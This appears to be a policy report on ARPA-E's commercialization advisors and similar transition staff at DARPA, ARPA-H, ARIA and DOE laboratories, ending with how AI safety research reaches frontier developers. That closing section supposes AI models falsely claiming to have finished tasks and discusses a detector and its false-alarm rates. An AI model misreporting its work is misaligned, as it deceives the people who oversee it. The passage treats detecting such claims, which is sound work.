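For the 2017 assessment, the National Academies committee had a consultant, Anna Goldstein, compare ARPA-E's awards with those of two other Energy Department offices. The Office of Science pays mainly for basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) pays for applied work. Goldstein counted the papers and patents credited to each award and left out projects led by national laboratories. The National Academies reported these results:

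| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Award money per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

Part of the lead in publications came from ARPA-E's larger and slightly longer awards. Once Goldstein adjusted for size, length, year and type of recipient, ARPA-E's awardees published at the same rate as the Office of Science's but still more than EERE's, and they had about three times the odds of getting a patent. The patent counts were early, since an ARPA-E project took four years on average to produce a patent and most had started less than four years earlier. ITIF (2018) later put the average at 0.52 patents and 2.42 publications per project.

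The committee looked at follow-on funding to judge whether anyone used the inventions, since papers and patents don't show that. It found that about a quarter of the teams or technologies had received some from public or private sources. It had no comparable figure for the other two offices.

Outcomes within ARPA-E varied greatly by type of organization. Start-ups held 64 percent of the awards that attracted private follow-on funding, and all 20 of the new companies came out of universities. Established firms had fewer patents, fewer papers and less follow-on funding than the others, but they usually pay for their own development and can keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. An advisor who worked mostly with start-ups would therefore look much more successful than one who worked mostly with large manufacturers, even if their advice were equally good.

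Projects with partner organizations also did better. T2M staff encourage partnerships, so their work may have helped. But the committee pointed out that good projects may find it easier to attract partners.

The committee came closest to examining T2M's results in a case study of SWITCHES, the semiconductor program. It praised the program's management and noted that ARPA-E had canceled 2 of the 14 projects within two years. But few of the major manufacturers had taken part, so it was unclear who would produce the new devices if they worked. The committee thought the program might need a T2M strategy designed for semiconductors. Requiring every team to write a T2M plan had evidently not been enough to bring in the manufacturers.

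The committee did not attempt a cost-benefit analysis, which it considered infeasible with the data available. In the summary of its National Academies assessment, it urged ARPA-E to follow awardees for at least ten years after their funding ends, and to start soon because the information would become harder to collect.

### The 2020 study: twice the patents, but no clear business advantage

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. According to Physics Today, they belonged to a first cohort of 60 awardees. The accepted manuscript, which predates an author correction in *Nature Energy*, compares the 25 start-ups with 1,262 other US clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. Some of those companies had applied to ARPA-E and been rejected, some had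 EERE funding, and the rest fit neither group.

The researchers adjusted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. They also repeated the analysis on 238 companies matched on these characteristics, including 23 of the 25 ARPA-E companies. The table gives the matched results, with the study's coefficients converted to ratios. Each ratio compares a group with the start-ups that had neither applied to ARPA-E nor received EERE money in 2010, so 2.0 means twice as much. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level.

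| Outcome | ARPA-E awardees | Rejected applicants | EERE awardees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | 2.2† | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | 1.9 | 0.1† | 1.8† |
| Odds of being acquired or going public | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Odds of surviving through 2019 | 1.4 | 0.3† | 0.8 |

The patent result is fairly solid, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times the normal rate. The business results are much less certain. The researchers found no clear difference between ARPA-E's start-ups and those that hadn't applied, which Physics Today reported as ARPA-E's start-ups faring no better. But the researchers' best estimate for venture capital in the matched sample was almost double the normal amount, with a range of 0.7 to 5.1 times. The study included so few companies that it could easily have missed a large benefit.

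The EERE awardees are the most useful comparison for judging what ARPA-E adds beyond funding, because they also had federal money but ARPA-E stood out at the time for its commercialization help and close management by technical staff. Both groups raised venture capital at about the same rate, but only ARPA-E's awardees filed more patents than other start-ups. ARPA-E's extra attention, if it had any effect on this cohort, seems to have led to more inventions without a detectable gain in investment. But Goldstein and colleagues suggest that program directors may have raised the patent count simply by encouraging teams to file.

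This still isn't a fair test of the advisors. ARPA-E made these awards in 2010, and the T2M program began around 2011, so many teams probably had little or no help from an advisor in their first year. The two groups also worked on different technologies. Nine of ARPA-E's 25 start-ups worked on energy storage and one on solar panels, while EERE funded eight solar companies.

The rejected applicants did so badly that comparing awardees with them is a doubtful measure of ARPA-E's effect. Awardees raised venture capital at about 18 times the rejected applicants' rate in the matched sample and about 4 times in the full sample. A research award of a few million dollars is unlikely to cause an 18-fold gap.

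The way these companies were selected may partly explain the result. ARPA-E doesn't normally name the applicants it rejects, but it published a list of 100 unfunded projects, with their teams' agreement, to help the teams make connections. These were 18 percent of the 565 applications it had rejected. Goldstein and colleagues regard the listed teams as relatively strong because ARPA-E had labeled them "encouraged". However, companies that already had a willing investor had less reason to join, so the list may have included an unusual number of companies short of money.

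### The 2026 evaluation: winners against rejected applicants

The second National Academies evaluation, released on August 20, 2026, found that companies ARPA-E selected for an award later had more patents and follow-on funding than applicants it did not select. Lowry's announcement doesn't give the size of either difference. Grist describes the winners as "much more likely" to get both.

In their 2020 study, Goldstein and colleagues also compared winners with rejected applicants and found that the winners did better on both patents and money. They found no clear business advantage only when they compared the winners with clean-technology start-ups in general. Neither Lowry nor Grist mentions a comparison of that kind in the 2026 evaluation.

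Several other differences would make a positive result more likely in 2026. The committee had more than 15 years of awards to study, while the 2020 study covered start-ups from a single year. The earlier study also stopped counting venture capital in 2017, before ARPA-E's companies raised much of the money they have now. And it covered a period when investors had mostly left clean technology after recent heavy losses. Young battery companies faced a very different funding market in 2012 than in 2021.

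The studies may also have measured follow-on funding differently. Goldstein and colleagues used venture capital for their main comparison and ran a separate test that included other private investment. ARPA-E's own definition of follow-on funding is much broader. If the 2026 committee used ARPA-E's records for the winners, it would have needed equally complete records for the rejected companies, which have no reason to tell ARPA-E about their later investments. Leaving out some of the rejected companies' funding would make the award look more effective than it was.

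Comparing winners with rejected applicants can also make an award look less effective than it was. Grist reports that about 40 percent of ARPA-E's grants led to "crowding in", in which other companies try to copy a technology after a start-up shows that it works. Some of those companies may be rejected applicants. If a winner's results help one of them raise money, ARPA-E has done some good, but the gap between the two companies shrinks.

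Congress ordered the evaluation and ARPA-E paid for it. Besides the member with investor ties, the committee included Karma Sawyer, who had worked at ARPA-E and now oversees national laboratory staff who have ARPA-E funding. The National Academies disclosed both conflicts and said they needed her experience running large research portfolios. Such ties are unlikely to affect a count of patents, but they could affect how generously a committee interprets that count.

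### How selection alone can produce a gap

A made-up example shows how much the choice of winners can matter. Suppose 100 companies apply for 20 awards. Twenty are strong, with a 50 percent chance of raising private money without help, and the other 80 have a 10 percent chance. The program directors judge well but not perfectly, so they pick 15 strong companies and 5 ordinary ones. Suppose also that the award doesn't change a company's chance of raising private money.

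| | Winners | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong companies | 15 | 5 |
| Ordinary companies | 5 | 75 |
| Expected to raise money | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

The winners are more than three times as likely to raise money, even though the award did nothing for them.

Now suppose the award does help and increases every winner's chance of raising money by 10 percentage points, so that half the winners succeed. An evaluator who compares winners with rejected companies will find a gap of 37.5 points, almost four times the award's real effect. If 8 of the 10 points came from the award money and 2 from the advisor, the advisor accounts for about a twentieth of the gap. Even an evaluator who knew the award's total effect exactly could not tell how much came from each.

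An evaluator who could tell which companies were strong would get the right answer by comparing the 15 strong winners with the 5 strong losers. Goldstein and colleagues tried to do this with the information they had. They adjusted for whether a start-up had raised venture capital before 2010, as 56 percent of ARPA-E's winners and 18 percent of the rejected start-ups had. They could not adjust for what a program director learned from reading the proposal and talking to the team, which matters a lot because so much at ARPA-E depends on the program director's judgment.

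Selection could also work in the opposite direction, because ARPA-E tends to prefer proposals with more uncertain results, and investors may avoid the companies that submit them. In that case, without an award, the winners would have done worse than other start-ups, and ARPA-E's help could have brought them up to average. Goldstein and colleagues note that their results are consistent with this. The large difference in earlier venture capital is some evidence against it, at least for companies funded in 2010.

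ARPA-E is not the only agency whose awardees do well. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a seed fund for young technology companies, many of them first-time applicants. According to Cohen et al. (2026), the fund's awardees are more likely than a control group to patent, attract private capital, be acquired or go public. An agency evidently doesn't need ARPA-E's exact arrangement of program directors and advisors to get such results.

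### What the $15.2 billion counts

ARPA-E's supporters often skip the comparisons and quote the total that its teams have raised, which was nearly $15.2 billion by early 2026. AAU (2026), a one-page brief from the Association of American Universities, whose members compete for research money, describes this sum as "more than tripling" ARPA-E's own investment. The sum is about 3.6 times the $4.21 billion that ARPA-E has provided, so the arithmetic is right, but the wording suggests that ARPA-E's money attracted the rest.

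ARPA-E's definition is much looser than that. In its annual report for fiscal year 2022, ARPA-E (2024) counts any commercial funding that a team receives, or that a funder commits, after the award takes effect. The money can support the original project or any work "directly or indirectly related" to it. So if a company wins $2 million for a battery material in 2012 and raises $500 million for a battery factory in 2021, the whole $500 million can count, even if the investors never heard of ARPA-E. Money that an investor promises and later withholds can also count, unless ARPA-E removes it.

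The total excludes the value of companies when they were sold, merged or listed on a stock market. ARPA-E reports that value separately, and by September 2022 it came to $21.8 billion for 26 companies. Adding the two figures would count some money twice, because a company's sale price partly reflects the cash investors put into it.

The total has also grown unevenly. The table combines ARPA-E's announcements with figures from the National Academies, from ITIF (2021) and from the Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), a group that campaigns for federal energy research. The averages are calculated from the totals.

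| Date | Private follow-on funding | Projects or teams | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (ARPA-E) | $850 million | 34 | $25 million |
| Early 2016 (National Academies) | $1.25 billion | 45 | $28 million |
| February 2017 (ARPA-E (2017)) | $1.8 billion | 74 | $24 million |
| March 2021 (ITIF) | $4.9 billion | 177 | $28 million |
| January 2022 (ARPA-E (2022)) | $9.87 billion | 185 | $53 million |
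| September 2022 (ARPA-E) | $11 billion | 200 | $55 million |
| May 2025 (Energy Sciences Coalition) | Nearly $15 billion | 258 | $58 million |

Between March 2021 and January 2022, the total raised doubled while the number of projects rose by only eight. Unless ARPA-E changed how it counted, companies already on the list must have raised most of the extra $5 billion. Many of their awards had probably ended years earlier, and climate investment in general boomed in 2021, so the doubling is not good evidence that the advisors' help improved.

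Most projects contribute nothing to the total. The 258 in the last row are about 15 percent of the 1,700 that ARPA-E has funded, so any figure for dollars raised per dollar spent depends heavily on which projects are counted. In 2015, ARPA-E reported that 34 projects had attracted $850 million after receiving about $135 million, a ratio of more than 6 to 1. But that $850 million was less than the $1.1 billion ARPA-E had invested in all its projects by then.

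Press accounts of the 2026 evaluation also give different totals. Hiar reports $15.2 billion from private equity investors, while Grist reports more than $20 billion in "additional funding". Grist may be including public money, but it doesn't explain the number.

It is also unclear how carefully ARPA-E checks what teams report. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) found that ARPA-E had not validated awardees' reports on how they were using their inventions. The auditors did not examine follow-on funding, which ARPA-E can often check against public announcements. Still, a private company can describe a funding round in flattering terms, and neither the company nor ARPA-E has much reason to revise the figure downward.

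The total shows that ARPA-E has funded technologies that investors later took seriously, and that a few of them attracted very large sums. To measure ARPA-E's effect, though, someone would have to estimate what the same companies would have raised without it.

### Studies that separate advice from money

Researchers have come closer to such an estimate elsewhere, by studying programs in which chance or a cutoff score decided who got help.

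*Financing Innovation* (2017), by the economist Sabrina Howell, is one of the best studies of how grant money affects companies. It uses the Energy Department's rankings of small businesses that had applied for research grants. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a difference in their later results is probably due to the grant. Howell found that a first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, from about 10 percent to 19 percent. These grants came with far less hands-on help than an ARPA-E award. She concluded that they worked mainly by paying for prototypes, and that the government's endorsement mattered little. The larger second-stage grants did not have a similar effect on venture capital.

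ARPA-E can't easily copy this method, because it doesn't follow its reviewers' ranking closely enough to have a clear cutoff.

There is evidence from Mexico that advice can help businesses even without money. In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018) studied 432 businesses, some of which were chosen by lottery to receive a year of subsidized consulting. The consulting raised productivity, and five years later the businesses that had been offered it employed about 50 percent more people than the others. But these were ordinary businesses that could improve their marketing or bookkeeping right away, while an ARPA-E team may not have a product for years. The consultants also spent roughly 200 hours with each business over the year. An ARPA-E advisor with 18 projects has at most about 100 hours a year for each.

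The closest match to T2M's methods is a trial with 116 Italian start-ups. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) reports that all the founders got ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. A randomly chosen half learned to treat their business idea as a theory, state what it predicted and test those predictions rigorously. Their companies performed better than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea. Since both groups got training, the trial shows that the kind of advice matters. The same approach would suit a T2M plan.

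When the researchers repeated the experiment with 759 firms, the founders they had trained in this way were more likely to abandon their ideas. This can be good for a public funder, because it frees people and money for something better. But a team that gives up early adds nothing to total follow-on funding, which is ARPA-E's main statistic, so a good advisor whose honest advice led a team to stop would look ineffective by that measure.

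Start-Up Chile, a government program for young companies, offers a more direct comparison of money with and without advice. It gave participants cash and office space, and gave some of them mentoring and regular progress meetings too. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, compared companies on either side of the program's cutoffs. They found that the full package improved performance significantly, but found no evidence that cash and office space alone helped.

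Howell's results seem to conflict with the Chilean ones on whether money alone helps. A likely reason is that energy companies need expensive prototypes before they can show investors anything, while many of the companies in Start-Up Chile could build a first product cheaply. ARPA-E's teams are much more like Howell's companies, so money should matter more for them than it did in Chile, though advice could still help as well.

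I-Corps, which NSF started in 2011, is weaker evidence that teaching scientists about customers works than people often claim. Small academic teams spend about seven weeks interviewing around 100 potential customers, with help from an experienced mentor. This is probably the closest match to the content of the first six months of a T2M plan. But there doesn't seem to be a randomized trial of I-Corps. NSF has mostly reported how many companies the teams formed and how much they raised, and teams that apply are already unusually interested in starting a company. The program also came with a standard grant of $50,000, so it never offered advice alone.

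Together, these studies make it plausible that T2M helps some teams, especially academics and first-time founders. The effect is probably much smaller than in Mexico, because an advisor can't shorten the years of testing a utility requires and many ARPA-E teams already have experienced managers.

### How ARPA-E could measure its advisors' effect

The cheapest test would use awards that ARPA-E has already made. An evaluator could compare start-ups funded in 2009 and 2010, before T2M began, with those funded in, say, 2013 and 2014. The investment market changed so much in those years that the evaluator would also need a comparison group, such as EERE's awardees, who faced the same market. If ARPA-E's start-ups raised money at about the same rate as EERE's before T2M and at a clearly higher rate afterward, that would be evidence that the advisors helped.

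Goldstein and colleagues have already done the first half of this work for companies funded in 2010. Repeating it for a later group would be fairly simple. The main weakness is that ARPA-E changed in other ways at the same time. For example, its program directors were gaining experience, and an evaluator could mistake their improvement for the advisors' contribution. Some of the early teams also got an advisor halfway through their awards, which would make T2M's effect look smaller.

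An evaluator could also test the effect of advisors' help by comparing projects whose advisors had different workloads. An advisor with 12 projects can give each one twice as much time as an advisor with 24. The evaluator should measure workload by the number of projects assigned, because the hours an advisor spends on a project depend on how it is going. Advisors may give more time to teams in trouble, or to teams that investors are already calling about. Sudden changes in workload would be the best cases, such as when an advisor leaves at the end of a term and a colleague takes over 10 projects for several months. The colleague's original projects would then lose attention for reasons unrelated to their quality. ARPA-E has the assignment records to do this, and the 2017 committee did a similar analysis of projects that changed program directors.

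A lottery would give the most convincing evidence of whether advisors' help makes a difference. ARPA-E could give every team the usual support and draw lots for extra advisor time, which would also be a fair way to share a scarce resource. It should draw lots among the projects within each advisor's portfolio. If it gave some advisors light workloads and others heavy ones, the results would mostly reflect differences among a dozen people.

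It is difficult to get enough projects to detect an improvement. If 25 percent of teams normally get follow-on funding, as in the 2017 assessment, ARPA-E would need the number of projects shown in the table for an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in that share at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Share with follow-on funding after extra advice | Projects needed in total |
|---|---|
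| 45% | About 180 |
| 35% | About 660 |
| 27% | About 15,000 |

ARPA-E selected 135 projects in fiscal year 2022. At that rate, it would need about 16 months to enroll enough projects to detect a 20-point improvement, and about five years for a 10-point improvement. It would then have to wait for the teams to raise money. It could not detect a 2-point improvement this way, since it has funded only about 1,700 projects in its history.

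Yet a 2-point improvement could be worth its cost. At the earlier estimate of $54,000 to $100,000 per team for three years of an advisor's time, each additional team that found funding would cost $2.7 million to $5 million, or one to two average awards. A trial that found no significant effect on funding would therefore not show that ARPA-E should dismiss its advisors.

ARPA-E could learn more from a lottery by also measuring outcomes that advisors influence sooner. It could check how many potential customers each team had interviewed by month six, whether the team had changed its cost target or first market as a result, and whether it had applied for its next funding before the award ended. These results would be available within three years. If teams with twice as much advisor time did none of these things more than other teams, the advice would probably not be helping them reach the market.

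## Similar transition staff at other research agencies

ARPA-E's advisors work for the agency and divide their time among many projects. DARPA, the military research agency, instead pays research teams to hire their own business person. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) contracts with outside organizations, from venture firms to engineering consultancies. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has a central office much like T2M, and the Energy Department runs a separate program that places company founders inside its national laboratories. None of these four seems to have published a comparison between the teams it helped and similar teams that got no help, so the choice among them depends mostly on how each arrangement works.

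### DARPA: a business hire inside the team

DARPA expanded a pilot of its Embedded Entrepreneurship Initiative in 2018. The program gives teams money to hire an experienced entrepreneur or executive, usually for one to two years. DARPA (2021) put the average at $250,000 per team, and a later DARPA page gives $310,000. Under the current call, open until April 2027, basic proposals should generally not exceed $350,000, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA opens solicitation to commercialize agency-funded defense technologies*. The basic period is 12 months. It can extend to 24 if the team also builds a minimum viable product, the simplest version a customer could use, according to Govly's *DARPA Commercial Solutions Opening for Embedded Entrepreneurship Initiative* (2026).

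The entrepreneur works for the team, and DARPA pays the team as it reaches commercial milestones. In an older call for small businesses, DARPA asked for someone who had worked in the target industry and had already commercialized an early-stage technology. A team could split the money among several people. For example, a medical-device team might hire a regulatory specialist for a few months and then a sales executive.

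DARPA also pays separately for a senior commercialization advisor to work with each team (OrangeSlices AI, *DARPA Solicitation*), so the $310,000 is not the full cost. That amount alone is about three to six times the earlier estimate for three years of an ARPA-E advisor's help on one project.

DARPA limits the expense by supporting only some teams. It planned to support 150 over five years, which would cost about $9 million a year at $310,000 each. DARPA's program managers, its equivalent of ARPA-E's program directors, nominate current teams, and the commercialization office decides after consulting the technical office. The commercialization office considers whether the government needs the technology, what competes with it, and what would happen if the government couldn't get it from a reliable supplier.

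Under the older call, the entrepreneur's work had to finish before the research award ended. DARPA warned that planning the work, amending the award and reaching the milestones could take 18 to 24 months. A team with a three-year award would have had to ask for help within the first 12 to 18 months, possibly before it had a working prototype. DARPA now also accepts former awardees and companies that have licensed or bought a DARPA-funded technology, so a team can apply once it knows what it has to sell.

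One company in the program, Beta Hatch, raises mealworms for animal feed. With the program's help, it hired a vice president of business development in 2020, lined up $20 million in potential sales and pre-sold its production capacity through 2021. An advisor with 18 projects can't do this kind of work for a team.

The overall results are harder to interpret. DARPA's *Commercial Strategy Office* reports $1.24 billion in private investment since 2018, across 146 funding rounds. It also reports $639.4 million in mergers and acquisitions and about $1.05 billion in state funds and other government awards, for a total of about $2.9 billion. Like ARPA-E's follow-on funding total, this figure has no comparison group, and it combines money that companies could spend with money that buyers paid to acquire them.

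The dates are puzzling too. DARPA (2024) credited the program with more than $1 billion in private investment since 2022. If both figures are correct and cover the same things, teams raised less than $240 million in 2018–2021 and after August 2024 combined. More importantly, DARPA's scorecard doesn't include how many of these technologies the military uses, although the office's main purpose is to get technology to the military.

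### ARPA-H: a central office under a new name

In October 2025, ARPA-H still called its transition staff the Project Accelerator Transition Innovation Office, or PATIO. The agency now calls it the Office of Commercialization on its website. ARPA-H announced that the office's director is Neil Wyant, who came from the venture arm of a Cleveland hospital system.

The work seems to have stayed much the same. ARPA-H's slide deck *DBWA Accelerating Program Transition* (2025) tells people to "work backwards" from where a technology might end up, such as an established company, a venture-backed company or a new start-up. The office looks for barriers on that route and helps prepare the project for its next funder or partner.

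The office serves ARPA-H's program managers as well as the research teams, so it has a chance to influence a program before the teams have committed to a design. But if a program manager wants a cheap device for rural clinics and a team would rather sell an expensive one to large hospitals, the team can't assume the office will take its side.

ARPA-H also brings in outsiders, through "partnership intermediary agreements". Federal law lets it sign these with nonprofits that have commercial expertise, which then deal with companies and universities on the government's behalf. ARPA-H says the main advantages are speed and flexibility. In July 2023 it signed the first such agreement for commercialization services, with Digitalis Commons, the nonprofit affiliate of a venture firm (Digitalis Commons, *The agreement seeks to expedite breakthrough health and healthcare innovations for patients*,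 2023). Such a nonprofit knows what investors want, but it has the same kind of conflict of interest as an ARPA-E advisor with investor ties, so ARPA-H needs rules on what the nonprofit can pass to the affiliated firm.

ARPA-H doesn't seem to have published how many advisors it has, how long they stay, what they cost per project or what they have achieved. Congress created the agency only in 2022, and a new medical product often takes longer to reach patients than the agency has existed.

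### ARIA: outside partners under contract

ARIA, which launched in January 2023, calls its outside organizations "activation partners". It planned to spend £30 million to £50 million on five to eight partners over three years (*Request for Proposal Activation Partners*, 2024). Almost 200 organizations applied and ARIA chose nine (Shah, *One year of Activation Partners*, 2026). One of them, Google DeepMind, receives no money from ARIA. If the budget stayed the same, the other eight would average roughly £4 million to £6 million each.

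ARIA has since expanded the program. Its *Activation Partners Request for Proposals* (2026) offered £100 million for up to eight to ten more partners. ARIA announced five that September, and its *Activation Partners* describes them as subject to final contract negotiations.

The partners employ the people who do the work. ARIA reimburses the partners' costs, reviews their progress every quarter and sets go/no-go milestones for each contract. Partners must support ARIA's programme directors and the researchers it funds, but they can also work with people ARIA hasn't funded, within its chosen research areas.

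The help a team gets depends heavily on the partner. Amodo Design, an engineering consultancy, builds equipment for 32 ARIA-funded teams. Shah says Amodo's hardware accelerated one robotics project by 6 to 12 months. Fifty Years teaches scientists to start companies. In 15 months, 86 participants founded 26 companies, which raised over £7.5 million, an average of about £290,000 per company. Convergent Research helps set up "focused research organisations", which are run like start-ups but produce scientific tools and knowledge for public use. This model could suit research that many people need but no company would pay for.

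Shah works for ARIA and was writing about its first year, so many of his figures count applications, events and attendance. He also reports that the UK's science department added £5 million to double the number of fellows on one partner's program, which places AI researchers in scientific laboratories. The extra funding is a good sign, but a weaker one because the department also sponsors ARIA.

Two of his lessons are more useful to anyone copying the model. The partners told ARIA that they needed more freedom in how they worked, and ARIA adapted its processes to each of them. Teams also tended to finish one partner's program and then need different help, so the partners are now linking their programs. An advisor who stayed with a project throughout could have introduced the team to the next partner.

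### The Energy Department: a founder inside the laboratory

The Lab-Embedded Entrepreneurship Program began in 2014 as Cyclotron Road, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its founder, Ilan Gur, had been a program director at ARPA-E and later became ARIA's first chief executive. The Energy Department extended the idea to Argonne, Oak Ridge and its renewable-energy laboratory in Colorado.

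The program looks for scientists and engineers who want to start a company around their own technology. It gives them two years of living costs, business training and money for research at the laboratory. The package usually comes to a few hundred thousand dollars per founder. Founders run their own companies but must follow the laboratory's rules and report on their progress.

This solves a problem that advice can't, because a founder developing a new battery material may need an electron microscope and people who know how to use it, and no early investor will pay for either. The department publicizes how much money the companies later raise, but the sites select founders competitively, so these totals, like ARPA-E's, don't show how much the program helped.

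### Loyalty, knowledge and continuity

| | DARPA | ARPA-H | ARIA | Laboratory program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the person | The research team | ARPA-H or a nonprofit working for it | The partner organization | The founder runs a company |
| Whom they answer to | The team, which has milestones from DARPA | The office's director or the nonprofit | The partner, which has a contract with ARIA | Mostly themselves, within the laboratory's rules |
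| How long the support lasts | Usually 1–2 years | Unclear | 3 years, with an option to extend | 2 years |
| Who gets help | A small number of teams | ARPA-H's programs | Researchers in ARIA's chosen areas | Founders who win a place |

People hired by a team have good reason to work hard for it, especially if they hope to join the company the project produces. But they also have a reason to keep the project going when they should recommend stopping it. An agency's advisor can be more candid because the job doesn't depend on any one team's success. Still, the agency's interests can differ from the team's. DARPA, for example, wants to keep investors from rival countries out of its companies, while a team short of cash might prefer to take the best offer.

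Outside partners have their own commercial interests. A venture firm that trains founders may steer them toward ideas it would like to invest in, even if licensing the technology to an established manufacturer would get it used sooner. ARIA says its partners get no exclusive right to invest in companies that emerge from their work. This lets other investors compete, but it doesn't remove the bias toward starting companies.

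The laboratory program's founders usually know the technology best, because they invented it or worked on it for years, but many have never sold anything. DARPA's embedded entrepreneurs may know the industry well but need several months of a 12-month contract to understand the technology. An advisor on the agency's staff has even less time to learn each technology but can compare it with the others in the portfolio. ARIA can choose specialists for particular tasks. Open Athena, one of its new partners, will place engineers inside research teams to build computational models.

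Whether a team's work continues smoothly after an award depends on who is still employed. A founder normally stays with the company, and an embedded entrepreneur may stay if there is a company to join and money for a salary. Otherwise the team loses that person's customer contacts. An agency can keep those contacts after a project ends if it records them before its own advisors leave. ARIA asks partners how their work will continue after its funding stops, and it looks for signs such as money from other funders and repeated use of their services. Some partners may keep going by shifting toward customers who can pay, and these may not be the researchers ARIA wanted to help.

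### When there are only a few possible users

These differences matter more when a technology can't reach an open market. Suppose an agency funds ten teams developing heat-resistant coatings for jet engines. A handful of companies make nearly all large jet engines, and no start-up will build a competing one. The teams already know who their customers are, but they need a manufacturer to spend engineers' time testing a coating and, if it works, to change a design that regulators have already certified.

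If ten embedded entrepreneurs each approached the same five manufacturers, that would make 50 relationships, and the manufacturers would probably soon stop answering. A single advisor at the agency could maintain just five, ask each manufacturer what temperatures and test results it cares about, and suggest the two or three coatings that fit. A manufacturer has more reason to trust this advice than a sales pitch from one team's employee.

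The advisor wouldn't have time to run the tests, though. Once a manufacturer agreed to try a coating, the agency could pay to add someone to the coating's team, preferably an engineer who had worked for an engine manufacturer. At DARPA's average of $310,000, three hires would cost $930,000, compared with $3.1 million for all ten teams. DARPA's program is the closest existing model because it combines a staff advisor with a hire for selected teams, although it emphasizes raising private investment more than these teams would need.

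A similar arrangement would suit research meant for a public body. A government advisor can more easily join other agencies' planning meetings and learn which official has a budget and when it becomes available. The team may still need its own engineer to adapt the technology to the agency's systems. An entrepreneur hired for a year could arrive just after one budget closed and leave before the next one opened, so the government advisor would have to keep the relationship going between budgets.

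Outside partners would be most useful here for specific technical work, such as building test equipment. A partner whose main skill is creating start-ups would be much less useful. The agency could also make one of the likely users a partner, since that company knows best what it would adopt. But its competitors might then hesitate to share their requirements, and the teams could end up designing for a single customer.

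## How publicly funded AI safety research reaches developers now

AI safety research is like the jet-engine coatings in that only a few organizations could use most of it. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide how to train and test them. Public funders pay for research on making these models safer, and some give grantees computing power or an expert to consult. This support mostly improves the research, and researchers are largely responsible for getting a developer to use the results. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have started to bring outside evaluators into their offices. Evaluators get far better access than most researchers, but their job is to judge the companies' safety work.

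### What counts as use

A safety method has reached practice if a developer regularly uses it to train models, test them before release or monitor them afterward, or if a government evaluator uses it in its own tests. A single trial or a citation in a company's paper doesn't count.

Developers' use of publicly funded research is easiest to see in testing, because they usually publish a "system card" with a major model, describing the tests they ran. They say much less about training, partly because competitors could copy it. A method invented at a university could therefore improve a commercial model without the inventors finding out. Developers also hire researchers whose work they like. They may then use the researcher's method, but the public funder loses the person who understood it best.

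### Why a good paper isn't enough

Suppose a university team wants to catch AI models that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. The team builds a detector that reads the numbers inside a model as it answers and flags likely false claims. It works well on a small model that anyone can download. (The example and its numbers are illustrative.)

The team now needs access to the internal workings of a current commercial model, because its detector has to read them. Customers normally see only the model's answers. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat its experiments on a much larger model. It may not know whether a developer has already tried the same idea privately, so it could spend a year repeating that work.

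If the detector still works, engineers have to build it into the software that runs the model, without noticeably slowing the answers. A graduate student's research code won't meet that requirement. Someone also has to retest the detector whenever the company changes the model, which can happen several times a year.

Showing that the detector works at full scale is a separate problem. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers. In a test with 2,000 honest answers, that is 20 mistakes, which may look fine in a paper. A company whose model gives 50 million honest answers a day would get 500,000 false alarms a day. If one reviewer can check 200 a day, the company would need 2,500 reviewers to check them all.

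With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the company would get 500 false alarms a day and need only two or three reviewers. But even a perfect score on 2,000 answers wouldn't prove that the detector is this good. If it flags none of *n* honest answers, the team can be 95 percent confident only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 honest answers, preferably from real use, and the developer has them.

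Finally, someone inside the company has to want the detector. The company's safety researchers may like the idea while the people who run the product worry about cost and delays. An ARPA-E team that can't interest a manufacturer can sometimes start a company and make the product itself, but the detector's inventors can't realistically do that because training a frontier model costs too much.

### What the public funders offer

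The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models and does its own research. It has put its budget at £66 million a year. It also runs the Alignment Project, a grant program that started in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies. The total had reached £27 million when AISI announced the first 60 grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At most 7.5 percent of the more than 800 applications succeeded.

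AISI considered "actionability" as well as scientific merit. Its staff worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants on their budgets, plans and "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would lead to safer AI. A theory of change is a little like a draft T2M plan, but applicants can write a convincing one without naming anyone who has agreed to try the result.

Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI can also provide computing power, investment from private funders, and a researcher who helps shape the project and discusses ideas with the team throughout. At the launch, the UK government said the computing power would be up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. The AISI researcher is the closest equivalent to a T2M advisor and may well know people at the developers. But AISI describes this role as scientific support, and its list of benefits doesn't include anyone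 responsible for getting a developer to use the results.

Some likely users of the Alignment Project's research help pay for it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also belong to the coalition. A company that pays for research has some reason to read it, but contributing to a shared fund doesn't oblige the company to test anything, just as ARPA-E's agreement with Duke Energy didn't oblige Duke to buy anything.

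The US National Science Foundation announced its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023. It planned to award $20 million over two years, part of it from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, in grants of up to $800,000. NSF generally pays university researchers and leaves them to run their projects. A team looking for users could apply to I-Corps, but starting a company wouldn't give the detector's inventors access to a frontier model.

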